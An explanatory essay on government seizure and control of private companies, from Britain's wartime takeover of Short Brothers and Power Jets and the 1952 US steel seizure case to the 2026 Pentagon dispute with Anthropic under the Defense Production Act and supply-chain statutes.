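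Cripps then used Defence Regulation 78, which ministers had added in July 1941. He explained that it let him transfer all of a company's shares to people he named, with the Treasury's consent (Hansard, 1943). When an MP asked why he had not simply requisitioned the company for a rent, he replied that requisition covered buildings and machines but not the business itself. A controller could give orders, but the shareholders still elected the directors, who had already blocked one reformer. Cripps did not always go so far. At General Aircraft, another manufacturer, he appointed a controller, and his answer in Hansard does not mention buying shares.

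The regulation set the price at what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The Treasury used the middle of the stock market prices for 17 March 1943, which came to 29s 3d per ordinary share and 22s 3d per preference share, according to Hansard (1943). It paid £1,472,182 in total. Shareholders had three months to appeal to an independent accountant chosen by the Lord Chief Justice. If he valued the shares more highly, the government had to pay the difference. The Earl of Listowel, who spoke for Labour in the Lords, thought this too generous because a lower valuation did not bind the shareholders.

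Some shareholders thought the price too low, and they had a good argument. A person who buys all of a company's shares gets control of it, and buyers usually pay extra for that. The shareholders wanted a proportionate share of the value of the whole business. The Court of Appeal rejected this claim in *Short v Treasury Commissioners*, holding that shareholders "are not, in the eye of the law, part owners of the undertaking." The House of Lords agreed in 1948. No single shareholder had owned enough shares to sell control, so none could charge for it, and the government acquired the whole company without paying extra for control.

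Most critics accepted that Cripps had to replace the managers. Lord Teviot, who opened the Lords debate, objected only to Cripps taking the shares. He suggested paying shareholders their usual dividend for the rest of the war, much as the government was paying the railways, and pointed out that shareholders, unlike trade unions, had no promise that their old rights would return. An MP had tried to annul Regulation 78 in August 1941 but, by Teviot's account, gave up after a minister assured him that it was only for wartime. Conservative MPs suspected Cripps, a socialist, of nationalising the aircraft industry by the back door. In April 1943 as many as 128 MPs, most of them Conservatives, backed a prayer against a related regulation on company directors (Hansard 1943).

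Geddes gave the best answer to Teviot, which was that Cripps meant to reorganise Shorts completely and it would have been unfair to let the shareholders bear the expense. Brabazon added that if the government stopped Shorts from making its own designs, the shareholders might sue for the damage to the firm's reputation and business. These are good reasons for buying the shares, but they do not explain why the regulation gave the old owners no right to buy them back. Cripps said only that a later government could offer to sell them back.

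The purchase was popular with the Labour movement. Listowel argued that the government should have the same power over capital as over labour, and one Labour MP told Cripps that his action had encouraged workers all over the country. Kirkwood had asked for this kind of evidence in 1940. But some workers at Shorts complained about the new management at a union meeting outside one of its factories in June 1943, as Cripps confirmed in Hansard (1943).

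In May 1944, an MP said that production at Shorts had risen since the purchase, and Cripps did not disagree (Hansard, 1944). Nobody can say how much of the rise came from public ownership, since the same new managers might have achieved it under a controller. The government never gave the company back. Its nominees still held the company's ordinary shares in 1952 and, through those shares, most of a successor company in Belfast (Hansard, 1952). The state sold that business to the Canadian manufacturer Bombardier in 1989.

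### Power Jets, 1944

Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, designed a jet engine, and he and a few backers formed Power Jets in 1936 to develop it. Cripps told MPs that the Air Ministry had let Whittle dispose of his rights on condition that the Crown could use the invention free of charge (Hansard, 1944). The government therefore had the right to use the invention long before it bought the company. Cripps wanted a research centre, and Power Jets already had the engineers and a factory.

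Private investors had put about £20,000 into Power Jets, but the money ran out in mid-1939. From then on the government paid all the company's costs and a fixed profit. Lord Sherwood said in Hansard (1944) that the government had by then spent more than £1 million, including about £350,000 on the factory and its equipment. Meanwhile, other firms were overtaking Power Jets. Rolls-Royce had taken over the production work from Rover. Grace's Guide says that with nearly every engine company designing its own jets, Power Jets could no longer earn a realistic income.

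Cripps did not use Regulation 78 this time. He told the directors that the government would soon take back the factory, leaving the company with nothing to do until the war ended, and offered to buy the company as an alternative. The directors chose to sell, as he related in Hansard (1944). The sale was formally voluntary, but the government owned the factory and was the company's only source of money.

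The Treasury at first refused to pay more than £100,000 for Power Jets. The directors reluctantly accepted about £135,000 in January 1944 after the ministry turned down arbitration, according to *Power Jets a brief resumé*. That was nearly seven times what private investors had put in, though taxpayers had financed most of the work. Whittle had given his shares to the state and received none of the money. In 1948 a royal commission awarded him £100,000.

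Dr Morgan, an MP, told Parliament that many of the smaller shareholders in Power Jets thought the terms unfair (Hansard, 1944). He asked about one who was a prisoner of the Japanese and could not vote on the sale. Cripps replied that this was a matter of company law. The owners of Shorts had been better protected in some ways. They had to sell, but an independent accountant could raise the price. The owners of Power Jets could in theory refuse to sell, but they had nobody to appeal to.

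Teviot feared that the purchase would create a state company that competed with private manufacturers. Sherwood assured him that the company would only do research, build prototypes and make small batches, and would share what it learned with industry. That assurance worried some Labour peers, one of whom asked whether private firms were getting a disguised subsidy. Sherwood answered that the public would get better engines in return.

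The two managing directors joined the new board, but the engineers soon left. In April 1946 the government turned the company into the National Gas Turbine Establishment and confined it to research, leaving industry to make the engines. Whittle had already left the board, and 16 specialist engineers resigned. An opposition MP claimed in Hansard (1946) that they would not be bossed about by civil servants with no technical training. The minister said only that some staff did not feel able to accept the new work. Both explanations may be true, since people who had built the first British jet engines had little reason to stay where they could no longer develop engines for production. The government had bought the company but could not make its engineers stay, and it would have the same difficulty with AI researchers.

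### Coal, Churchill and the 1945 election

Many Labour MPs and the miners' union wanted the government to take over the coal industry completely during the war. Churchill refused. In an answer about aircraft in April 1943, he had said he could not conceive of nationalising the industry "without consulting not only the House but the country" (Hansard, 1943). That October he took the same position on coal, saying the government would do anything the war required, however controversial, but other controversial changes would have to wait for an election.

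Churchill had a constitutional reason for this and a political one. The House of Commons, elected in 1935, had extended its own term past the normal five years because of the war. Conservatives held most of the seats, and many would have fought nationalisation, which could have split the coalition. The miners' supporters replied that the war did require nationalisation, because output was falling and dual control was not working. Churchill's test could not settle that disagreement, since each side could claim that its position served the war effort.

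The coalition had no such difficulty buying a single failing company. In 1943 it used Regulation 78 to buy the Nottingham and Clifton Colliery, paying sixpence for each £1 share, or £507 in all. The company owed far more than the purchase price, and by the end of 1946 the ministry had advanced it nearly £180,000.

The wartime powers also had a legal limit. In the last months of the war, a minister who wanted land for a civil aircraft project reported that he could have taken it under the Defence Regulations for a military aircraft. According to a memorandum on History Commons, his advisers told him that the wording did not cover a civil project, so he had to look for another power.

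Labour left the coalition in May 1945 and fought the July election on a manifesto that promised public ownership of coal, inland transport and several other industries. It won 393 of the 640 seats. Parliament then passed a separate Act for each industry. The mines became public property on 1 January 1947, and a tribunal valued them at about £165 million. The coal Act took the mines but not the shares in the companies, which continued to exist to distribute the compensation. *Scottish Insurance Corporation, Limited v Wilsons & Clyde Coal Company Limited* (ICLR, 1949) arose when one of these companies wanted to pay off its preference shareholders before it closed down.

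Railway shareholders received government stock in exchange for their holdings on 1 January 1948. Sir Waldron Smithers, a Conservative MP, had complained beforehand that they would lose nearly half their income. By his figures, it would fall by about 41 per cent, from the wartime payment of £43 million a year to £25.5 million. He assumed the stock would pay 2.5 per cent interest, but it paid 3 per cent, so the loss was smaller. The wartime payment was also a poor guide to the railways' value, because the companies had received it whether or not they earned it.

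Wartime control of an industry did not determine who owned it afterwards. The railways and mines stayed in private hands during the war, and Parliament nationalised both after it. Most aircraft companies stayed private until 1977, even though the government had bought Short Brothers during the war. Churchill had promised that peacetime policy would not follow from particular uses of wartime powers, and for whole industries that proved true. But the shareholders of Short Brothers lost their company permanently under a regulation that ministers had presented as a wartime measure.

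## The steel seizure of 1952 and the Supreme Court

On 8 April 1952 President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the American steel industry, a few hours before its workers planned to strike. American troops were fighting in Korea, but Congress had not declared war. Truman did not rely on any particular statute. The steel companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Truman had exceeded his powers. The workers then went on strike for more than seven weeks.

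### From the expiring contracts to the seizure

The steelworkers' contracts were due to run out at the end of 1951. Their union, the United Steelworkers, asked for 22 changes, including higher pay and a "union shop", in which every employee has to join the union. *Analysis of Work Stoppages During 1952* (Herlihy, Tabroff and Willis, 1953), a Labor Department report, says the companies made no counter-offer on wages. The government was controlling wages and prices to hold down inflation, and officials would not promise in advance to let steel prices rise enough to cover a wage increase. According to the ABA Journal, talks stalled after price officials cut back the increases the industry wanted.

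On 22 December Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, which had members from industry, the unions and the public. It could recommend terms but not impose them. The union put off its strike while the Board worked. In March 1952 the public and union members recommended raising pay by 17.5 cents an hour in three steps, improving holidays and shift pay, and adopting the union shop. The union accepted and the companies refused.

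Charles Wilson, who had helped run the War Production Board and now directed defence mobilisation, called the proposed wages a serious threat to economic stability. He resigned when Truman disagreed. In early April the companies offered a raise of 9 cents an hour and no union shop. The union insisted on the Wage Stabilization Board's full terms and set its strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

In the preamble to his order (Truman Library, *Executive Order 10340*), Truman cited the national emergency he had proclaimed in December 1950 and the fighting in Korea. He claimed authority under "the Constitution and laws of the United States" and as commander in chief, but did not name a specific law. He directed Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of the mills and keep them running.

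The steel companies' managers would continue to run the mills, collect and spend money in the companies' names and pay dividends, unless Sawyer decided otherwise. He appointed each company's president as its operating manager for the United States, as officials had done in the wartime coal mines. But the order let Sawyer set wages and working conditions, so he could impose the terms the companies had just refused. Truman set no date for returning the mills. Sawyer was to return each one when he judged that national defence no longer required him to hold it and that it would keep operating.

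The union called off the strike at once. The next morning Truman told Congress that he had acted reluctantly and that it might prefer another course. He wrote again on 21 April that Congress could reject the seizure. Congress neither approved nor ended it.

### The routes Truman did not take

The companies said Truman should have used the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947 (the Taft-Hartley Act), which Congress had passed over his veto. Under the act, a president who thinks a strike would endanger national health or safety appoints a board of inquiry. After the board reports, the government can ask a judge for an injunction forbidding the strike for up to 80 days. Workers vote on their employer's final offer near the end of that period. If they reject it, they may strike, and the president reports to Congress.

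Truman did not use the Taft-Hartley Act's injunction procedure because it could not stop a strike that was about to begin, and because the union had already waited 99 days. In his letter of 21 April he added that an injunction would be unfair because it would keep the men at their old wages after a government board had recommended a rise. The companies, which had rejected the board's terms, would have welcomed the delay in raising wages.

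Truman's point about fairness was stronger than his point about speed. On 3 December 1952 he used the act against a strike at a locomotive company's plant in Dunkirk, New York, which was making pipe for atomic energy facilities. The board of inquiry reported on 11 December, a judge ordered the strikers back the next day, and most had returned by the middle of the month. A nine-day delay would have hurt steel production, but Truman could have started the process in March, when the companies rejected the Board's proposal.

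Truman also had some power to take property under the DPA. For land and factories, the act required condemnation, a court procedure in which the government takes property and pays for it. The government's lawyers admitted that the government had not met the act's conditions. They told the Supreme Court that the procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

The third possibility was the Selective Service Act of 1948, under which the president could seize a plant that did not fill a military order on time. The Truman Library's *Steel Strike 1952* notes that the steel companies were not behind on government orders. Justice Tom Clark still thought the act was the proper route. The 1940 version of the law covered a producer that "refused" to supply the government, but the 1948 version covered one that "refuses or fails" to do so, which could include a mill closed by a strike.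 To use it, Truman would have had to place orders under the act and wait for the companies to miss a deadline.

*This Day in Labor History* (2013), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, argues that Truman was thinking of the November election, in which the Democrats needed a large union turnout. He could have had that in mind and still believed the companies were to blame for the deadlock.

### The argument before Judge Pine

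On 9 April, a federal judge in Washington refused to halt the seizure. By the time the case came before another judge two weeks later, David Pine, people were asking what else Truman might seize. Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* records that when a reporter asked Truman whether he could take over newspapers and radio stations, he replied that in similar circumstances a president had to do "whatever is for the best of the country".

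Holmes Baldridge, who argued the government's case on 24 April, made matters worse. He agreed with Pine that no statute authorised the seizure and relied instead on the president's general executive power under the Constitution. Pine asked whether that power was unlimited in a great enough emergency. Baldridge supposed that it was, "if you carry it to its logical conclusion". He named only two limits, the ballot box and impeachment. He also said that the president alone decides whether an emergency exists and that courts cannot review his decision.

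When Baldridge cited earlier seizures, Pine answered that a man who steals your wallet has not set a precedent that makes the theft valid. He wanted a case in which a court had approved a seizure that no statute authorized. He also asked what a court could do if the president told the Secretary of Commerce to have Baldridge executed. The next day Baldridge cited an 1861 case in which Chief Justice Roger Taney found that the Army was holding a man unlawfully but left it to President Lincoln to act on the ruling. Pine suggested that Taney had stopped there because he lacked the physical force to free the man.

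Critics in Congress and the press took Baldridge to be claiming that a president could do as he liked. A few days later Truman tried to repair the damage by writing in a letter that the Constitution did limit his powers. He had little public support even before the seizure. Gallup had found in February that only 22 per cent of Americans approved of the way he was doing his job, and the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center describes widespread criticism of the seizure itself.

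Pine ruled against the government on 29 April. He accepted that a nationwide strike could do great damage, but thought a court would do more by giving some support to a claim of "unlimited and unrestrained Executive power". The steelworkers went on strike immediately. An appeal court suspended Pine's order the next day, and the union sent its members back on 2 May at Truman's request.

Truman then called both sides to the White House and warned that he would order a wage increase if they did not settle. That weekend, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case and barred any such increase until it ruled. The talks broke off. Without the threat of an imposed increase, the companies could wait for the judgment.

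### How the majority reasoned

The government first asked the justices to avoid the constitutional question. It argued that the companies did not need an injunction because they could sue for money afterwards if the seizure proved unlawful. Justice Hugo Black doubted that they could, because earlier cases suggested that the Court of Claims might not pay for property that officials had taken unlawfully. The harm to a running business would also be hard to measure. The Court therefore ruled on the constitutional question, 55 days after the seizure.

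Black, writing for the majority, held that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No act allowed this seizure, and in 1947 Congress had turned down a proposal to allow such seizures. Truman could not rely on his position as commander in chief, because settling labour disputes at home is a job for lawmakers even when troops are fighting abroad. He also could not rely on his duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, because he was carrying out a policy of his own. Black compared the order to a statute because in it Truman had stated reasons for a policy, laid down rules and authorised an official to make more of them, which the Constitution leaves to Congress.

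Six justices voted against Truman, but only Black and William Douglas wrote as if a president could never seize a business without Congress. Douglas reasoned that the government must compensate an owner whose property it seizes, and only Congress can raise the money. He concluded that only Congress could authorise a seizure or make one lawful afterwards. He also warned that although Truman had used the power to help workers get a raise, another president could use it to hold wages down and break unions.

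Felix Frankfurter relied on Congress's decision in 1947 not to give the president a general power to seize plants in emergencies. Congress had passed at least 16 laws since 1916 that allowed seizures, each limiting when they could happen or how long they could last. It considered the general power while drafting the Taft-Hartley Act, but the House voted it down by more than three to one. The chairman of the Senate's labour committee explained that Congress would deal with each emergency as it arose. Frankfurter considered this as clear as a written prohibition. He summarised Congress's message to the president as "You may not seize", with an instruction to come back to Congress if he needed the power.

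Frankfurter's history is hard to dismiss because Congress had discussed seizure and chosen a different remedy. Still, Congress did not write a ban on seizure into the act. Legislators reject amendments for many reasons, and some may have opposed a permanent power without wanting to forbid a brief seizure in wartime. The government also argued that the act was not meant to be the only way of handling such disputes.

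Frankfurter also thought that long practice could give a president a power that the Constitution does not mention. He gave the example of public land. Over 80 years, presidents had temporarily withdrawn land from settlement 252 times without a statute, and Congress had let them. He found only three precedents supporting Truman, all of them seizures by Roosevelt in the second half of 1941.

Clark and Harold Burton took narrower positions. Clark believed that a president has emergency powers beyond those in statutes, but not where Congress has already laid down a procedure for that emergency. Burton left open what a president might do about an imminent invasion.

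### Jackson's three categories

Robert Jackson, who as attorney general had defended Roosevelt's seizure of North American Aviation, wrote the opinion that later judges have relied on most. He argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done about the same subject. He sorted cases into three groups, which an invented firm, Lakeside Steel, can illustrate.

Suppose Congress passes a law allowing the president to seize any mill that misses the deadline on a military order by 30 days or more. Lakeside misses one by 40 days, and the president seizes its mill. Jackson thought a president's authority was greatest when Congress had authorised the act, because the president then had his own powers and all those that Congress could give him. Lakeside could argue that the order was not military or that it had delivered in time, and it could claim compensation. But it would have little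 hope of persuading a court that the president had no power to seize the mill.

Suppose an enemy bombs several steelworks, and the president orders Lakeside to keep an idle furnace ready for 30 days in case the Army needs armour plate. No statute covers such an order, and Congress has never discussed one. Jackson called this kind of situation a "zone of twilight", in which the president and Congress may share a power or it may be unclear which of them has it. He expected the outcome to depend more on events than on legal theory. Clark would have asked how grave the emergency was, while Black's reasoning would have required a statute.

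In the last case, Congress debates whether to let the president seize steel mills to prevent strikes. It votes the idea down and gives him a procedure for seeking an injunction instead. When Lakeside's workers threaten to strike, the president seizes the mill anyway. Jackson put Truman's seizure in this category, writing that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he defies the will of Congress. Such a president can win only if the Constitution gives him sole authority over the matter.

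Jackson's categories are hard to apply. The case often depends on whether Congress refused a power or merely failed to grant it, and judges must decide that by interpreting old debates and rejected amendments. Jackson called his grouping somewhat oversimplified.

Jackson also refused to let a president claim emergency powers without a statute. The government had argued that Truman could seize mills to supply the troops he had sent to Korea. Jackson found this alarming, because a president could then increase his power at home by sending soldiers abroad. He recalled that Germany's constitution after the First World War let its president suspend basic rights in an emergency. German governments used this power more than 250 times in 13 years before Hitler had the rights suspended, and they were never restored. In Britain, ministers got their wartime powers from Parliament, which could remove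 them from office. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only when someone other than the executive controls them.

### The dissent and what the Court left open

Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented, joined by Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton. He began with the war in Korea, where American forces had suffered more than 108,000 casualties. Congress had voted $130 billion since June 1950 for defence and military aid. The Secretary of Defense had sworn, and the companies had not contradicted, that 84 per cent of the output of certain alloy steels went into military goods and that a stoppage would immediately curtail weapons production.

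Vinson argued that Truman had a duty to carry out the military programmes Congress had approved, and that because those programmes needed steel, keeping the mills open preserved them until Congress could decide. He gave examples of earlier presidents who had acted first and won approval later, including Lincoln, who seized railway and telegraph lines at the start of the Civil War. Within hours of the seizure, Truman had told Congress what he had done and invited it to overrule him.

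His account of the emergency was persuasive, and the majority hardly disputed it, but his argument about Congress was weaker. If a president may keep a seized business until Congress stops him, he can veto the bill that would stop him, and Congress then needs two-thirds of both houses to override. Under the majority's rule, a president has to win a vote in Congress before seizing a business.

The government could still seize private firms after the ruling. Black wrote that Congress could undoubtedly authorise the taking of private property and make rules to settle labour disputes. The decision also did not affect existing seizure statutes, including the 1916 law on railroads. Frankfurter would not say whether a president could order a short seizure that ended automatically unless Congress approved it.

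### The strike and the shortage of steel

The government gave up the mills on 2 June, and more than half a million steelworkers walked out, along with about 30,000 iron-ore miners. On 10 June Truman asked Congress for the power the Court had said he lacked. As an alternative, which he advised against, Congress could let him seek an injunction without first appointing a board of inquiry. Congress did neither and instead recommended that he use the Taft-Hartley Act as it stood, but he still did not. It also took away the Wage Stabilization Board's power to recommend settlements.

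The strike lasted 53 days. Truman announced on 24 July, in *Statement by the President on the Settlement of the Steel Strike* (1952), that six major companies had reached agreement with the union on the main issues. Some smaller mills stayed shut into August. The steel strike accounted for about two-fifths of the 59.1 million working days that Americans lost to strikes that year.

The workers got an average raise of roughly 16 cents an hour, well above the companies' April offer, but they did not get everything the Board had recommended. The improvements in holidays and shift pay were close to what the companies had offered before the seizure. The two sides compromised on the union shop. New employees had to apply for membership but could withdraw between their 15th and 30th day at work, and existing non-members did not have to join.

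The companies did best on prices. Officials had said that the price-control law allowed an increase of $2.84 a ton, but they now approved an average of $5.65, almost twice as much. In April, Truman had told Congress that giving in to the industry's demand for a large price increase would wreck the government's effort to control inflation.

Military steel did run short, but more slowly than officials had predicted. Herlihy and colleagues report that the Army's largest shell factory closed for lack of steel, and that makers of munitions and military trucks warned of imminent cuts. In July the Secretary of Defense said that the defence programme was "grinding to a halt". Lawyers, Guns & Money reports that output of tanks, trucks, bazooka rockets and mortar shells fell by more than half, but gives no source for the figure.

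In April, however, officials had sworn that even a brief stoppage would be disastrous because there was little steel in reserve. The most serious effects that Herlihy and colleagues describe came after more than a month without production. They record closed factories and lay-offs at home, but no shortage of ammunition among the troops in Korea. Officials were looking for ways to restart production of the scarcest alloys at selected plants, and Truman was reportedly considering a partial seizure under the Selective Service Act. The country could bear a stoppage of some weeks, but probably not a much longer one.

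### How later courts have used Jackson's opinion

Jackson wrote only for himself, but the Supreme Court adopted his approach in 1981. *Dames & Moore v. Regan* concerned the agreement that freed American hostages in Iran. William Rehnquist, Jackson's former law clerk, wrote the opinion. He found that a statute authorised the president to transfer frozen Iranian assets. No statute authorised him to suspend Americans' lawsuits against Iran, but the Court upheld the suspension, noting that Congress had long accepted similar settlements. Rehnquist added that real cases fall along a spectrum rather than neatly into Jackson's three categories.

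Presidents who acted against the will of Congress have both lost and won at the Supreme Court. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) the Court ruled against President George W. Bush's military trials at Guantánamo Bay because they broke rules that Congress had set. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) the president won a dispute over a law that required passports to list Israel as the birthplace of citizens born in Jerusalem if they asked. The Court held that only the president can decide which foreign governments to recognise, and over which territory. Jackson had this kind of exclusive power in mind, and it is very different from the power to run steel mills. In *Trump v. United States* (2024) the Court used Jackson's description of such powers to define the official acts for which a former president can never be prosecuted.

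The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) dealt with tariffs that President Trump had imposed under a 1977 emergency law. The government conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, so the case depended on whether Congress had given him that power. The law let him "regulate" imports in an emergency, and the Court held, by six votes to three, that this did not include taxing them. Three of the six added that a president who claims an extraordinary power needs clear permission from Congress, even under an emergency statute. The other three in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the law settled the case. A president who seized a company under a loosely worded emergency law would therefore have to show that Congress had actually authorised the seizure before he could claim the strong position that Jackson described.

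## The Defense Production Act and the threat to Anthropic in February 2026

On Tuesday 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday evening to let the military use its Claude models without the company's restrictions. He threatened that if Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk. There is no public record of an order against the company under the Act.

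### What the Act allows today

Congress gave the Act seven titles in 1950, and the Congressional Research Service lists three still in force. Title I covers priorities and allocations, Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies for producers, and Title VII covers various other powers. Title II's requisition powers lapsed in 1953, and Congress has not restored them. The Act therefore no longer lets officials requisition a company's chips or model weights, and it does not let them seize and run the company.

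In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains that presidents regularly use priority orders under Title I to buy things for the military, including software. Title I lets the president compel a capable company to accept a contract. It also lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires, which is how officials rationed copper and aluminium during the Korean War. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, found that the government has barely used the allocation power since, so courts have had few chances to decide how far it goes.

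According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must first find that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without serious hardship for civilian buyers. But the statute's wording applies this test to controls on a material's general distribution, so the test may not protect a single company that receives an order. If the test does apply, the government would have trouble showing that Claude is scarce, because one customer's use of the model does not use it up, though the chips needed to run it may be in short supply.

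Title VII lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used it in an executive order that made AI companies report on their training runs, model weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Republicans called even this overreach, and the government has since rescinded the order. The order set a precedent for applying the Act to AI, but having to file reports is a much smaller burden than having to supply the military.

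Title VII also protects companies from antitrust law when they cooperate under a government-approved voluntary agreement. The railroads asked for similar protection in 1917, and the attorney general refused. In June 2026 President Trump used this part of the Act for munitions makers, after the war against Iran had raised concern about missile stocks, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* says the agreements would allow cooperation that might otherwise count as anti-competitive.

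### The renewals of 2025 and 2026

The Act's temporary powers expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived them in November until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). A few provisions, including the one on voluntary agreements, never expire. By the time Hegseth made his threat, Congress had extended the rest of the Act to 30 September 2026.

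The Act did not lapse that September either. Trump signed a stopgap spending law early in the month, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the powers the law extended. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the relevant part of the law, moved the Act's expiry date to 11 December 2026 and changed nothing else in the Act.

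In April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 and let the president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit might restrain a president less than it seems to, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves. By mid-August the Senate had no matching bill.

### The dispute over two restrictions

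Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account of the dispute, given in a later court filing. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy for government. In September 2025 it asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement.

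In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. The Pentagon had originally accepted Anthropic's terms, but the company's two restrictions conflicted with the new policy.

Hegseth told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that no company would dictate the terms on which the Pentagon made operational decisions or object to individual uses, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. The Pentagon also claimed that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in the American raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and had raised this with Palantir, the software company through which the military used the model. Amodei denied this and said that the two restrictions had never stopped the Pentagon from doing its work.

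The Pentagon had a good argument that elected governments and the laws that bind them, rather than suppliers, should decide how a country fights. A commander may not be able to wait for a software company to interpret its usage policy. But the law that was supposed to set the limits barely covered military AI. Rozenshtein thinks that Congress caused the dispute by failing to set rules for autonomous weapons and surveillance, and that Anthropic would probably have been more comfortable selling to the military with such rules in place.

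The Pentagon also depended on Claude, which was then the only AI model in its classified systems. A defence official told Axios before the meeting that "we need them and we need them now". Elon Musk's xAI had just agreed to supply its Grok model for classified work, and the Pentagon was speeding up talks with OpenAI and Google, but it was unclear whether any of their models could replace Claude.

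On 27 February, the day of the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. He and Hegseth announced on social media that they intended to remove the company from the federal supply chain, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) recounts. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. His department then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

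### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different statutes. The company challenged one designation in a federal court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| Statute | What counts as a risk | Court | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | District court, California | The court struck down the designation and permanently barred it |
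| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Sabotage, malicious changes, theft of data or other manipulation of a product by "any person" | D.C. Circuit | The designation is in force, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that a company enforcing its contract in good faith was not an adversary committing sabotage, and found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She wrote that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", in a passage quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

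The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the second statute depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulating the product.

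By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited times when Claude had reportedly refused government tasks, though Anthropic had later resolved those refusals.

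Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think Congress meant to let the government blacklist a company for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The rest of the definition supports her, since the other acts it lists are sabotage, malicious changes and theft of data, which are all hostile. On the majority's reading, almost any supplier that decides what its software will refuse to do could be a supply-chain risk. Katsas answered that "manipulate" does not always imply bad intent, and that a military user has the same problem whatever the supplier's motive.

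On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided.

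### What a DPA order could have demanded

Neither lawsuit tested the Defense Production Act. The day after the ultimatum, Rozenshtein argued that what the Act allowed depended on what Hegseth wanted. He considered three possible demands, which were faster access to Claude, the same Claude without the contractual restrictions, and a retrained Claude.

The legal case is easiest when the government only wants faster access. Suppose Anthropic has enough spare chips for one large job, and the navy and a bank both want Claude to check their software. A priority order would put the navy first without changing the model or the terms of use. In Jackson's categories, the president would be acting with the clear approval of Congress. But the Pentagon already had access to Claude, and its complaint was about the terms.

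The second demand would have Anthropic supply the same model under a contract without the two restrictions. The government's best argument is that the product would not change, because the model would have the same weights and abilities. The allocation power also expressly lets the president set conditions on the supply of a service.

Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it sells nobody a version without them. The Commerce Department's regulations let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. But these defences are weak, because the Commerce Department can order otherwise. Anthropic had also weakened its case by dropping its other restrictions for the Pentagon, which makes its terms look negotiable.

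Its better argument comes from the statute. Baker thinks Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily sell. But the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the position that the DPA already allows this. Rozenshtein adds that courts are suspicious when officials claim vast powers from vague wording, and he cites the Supreme Court's tariff decision of February 2026. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on that principle, however. It is also less help against the DPA than against the tariff law, because Congress plainly wrote the DPA to let presidents give orders to companies.

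Charlie Bullock, who has also studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. The history of that power somewhat supports Anthropic, because wartime officials used allocation to divide scarce goods among competing users, whereas in 2026 the Pentagon had all the access to Claude it needed and wanted to change Anthropic's terms. A judge who read the Act literally could still side with the Pentagon.

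The government's case would be weakest if it ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. But the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, and the government could argue that retraining is such a service.

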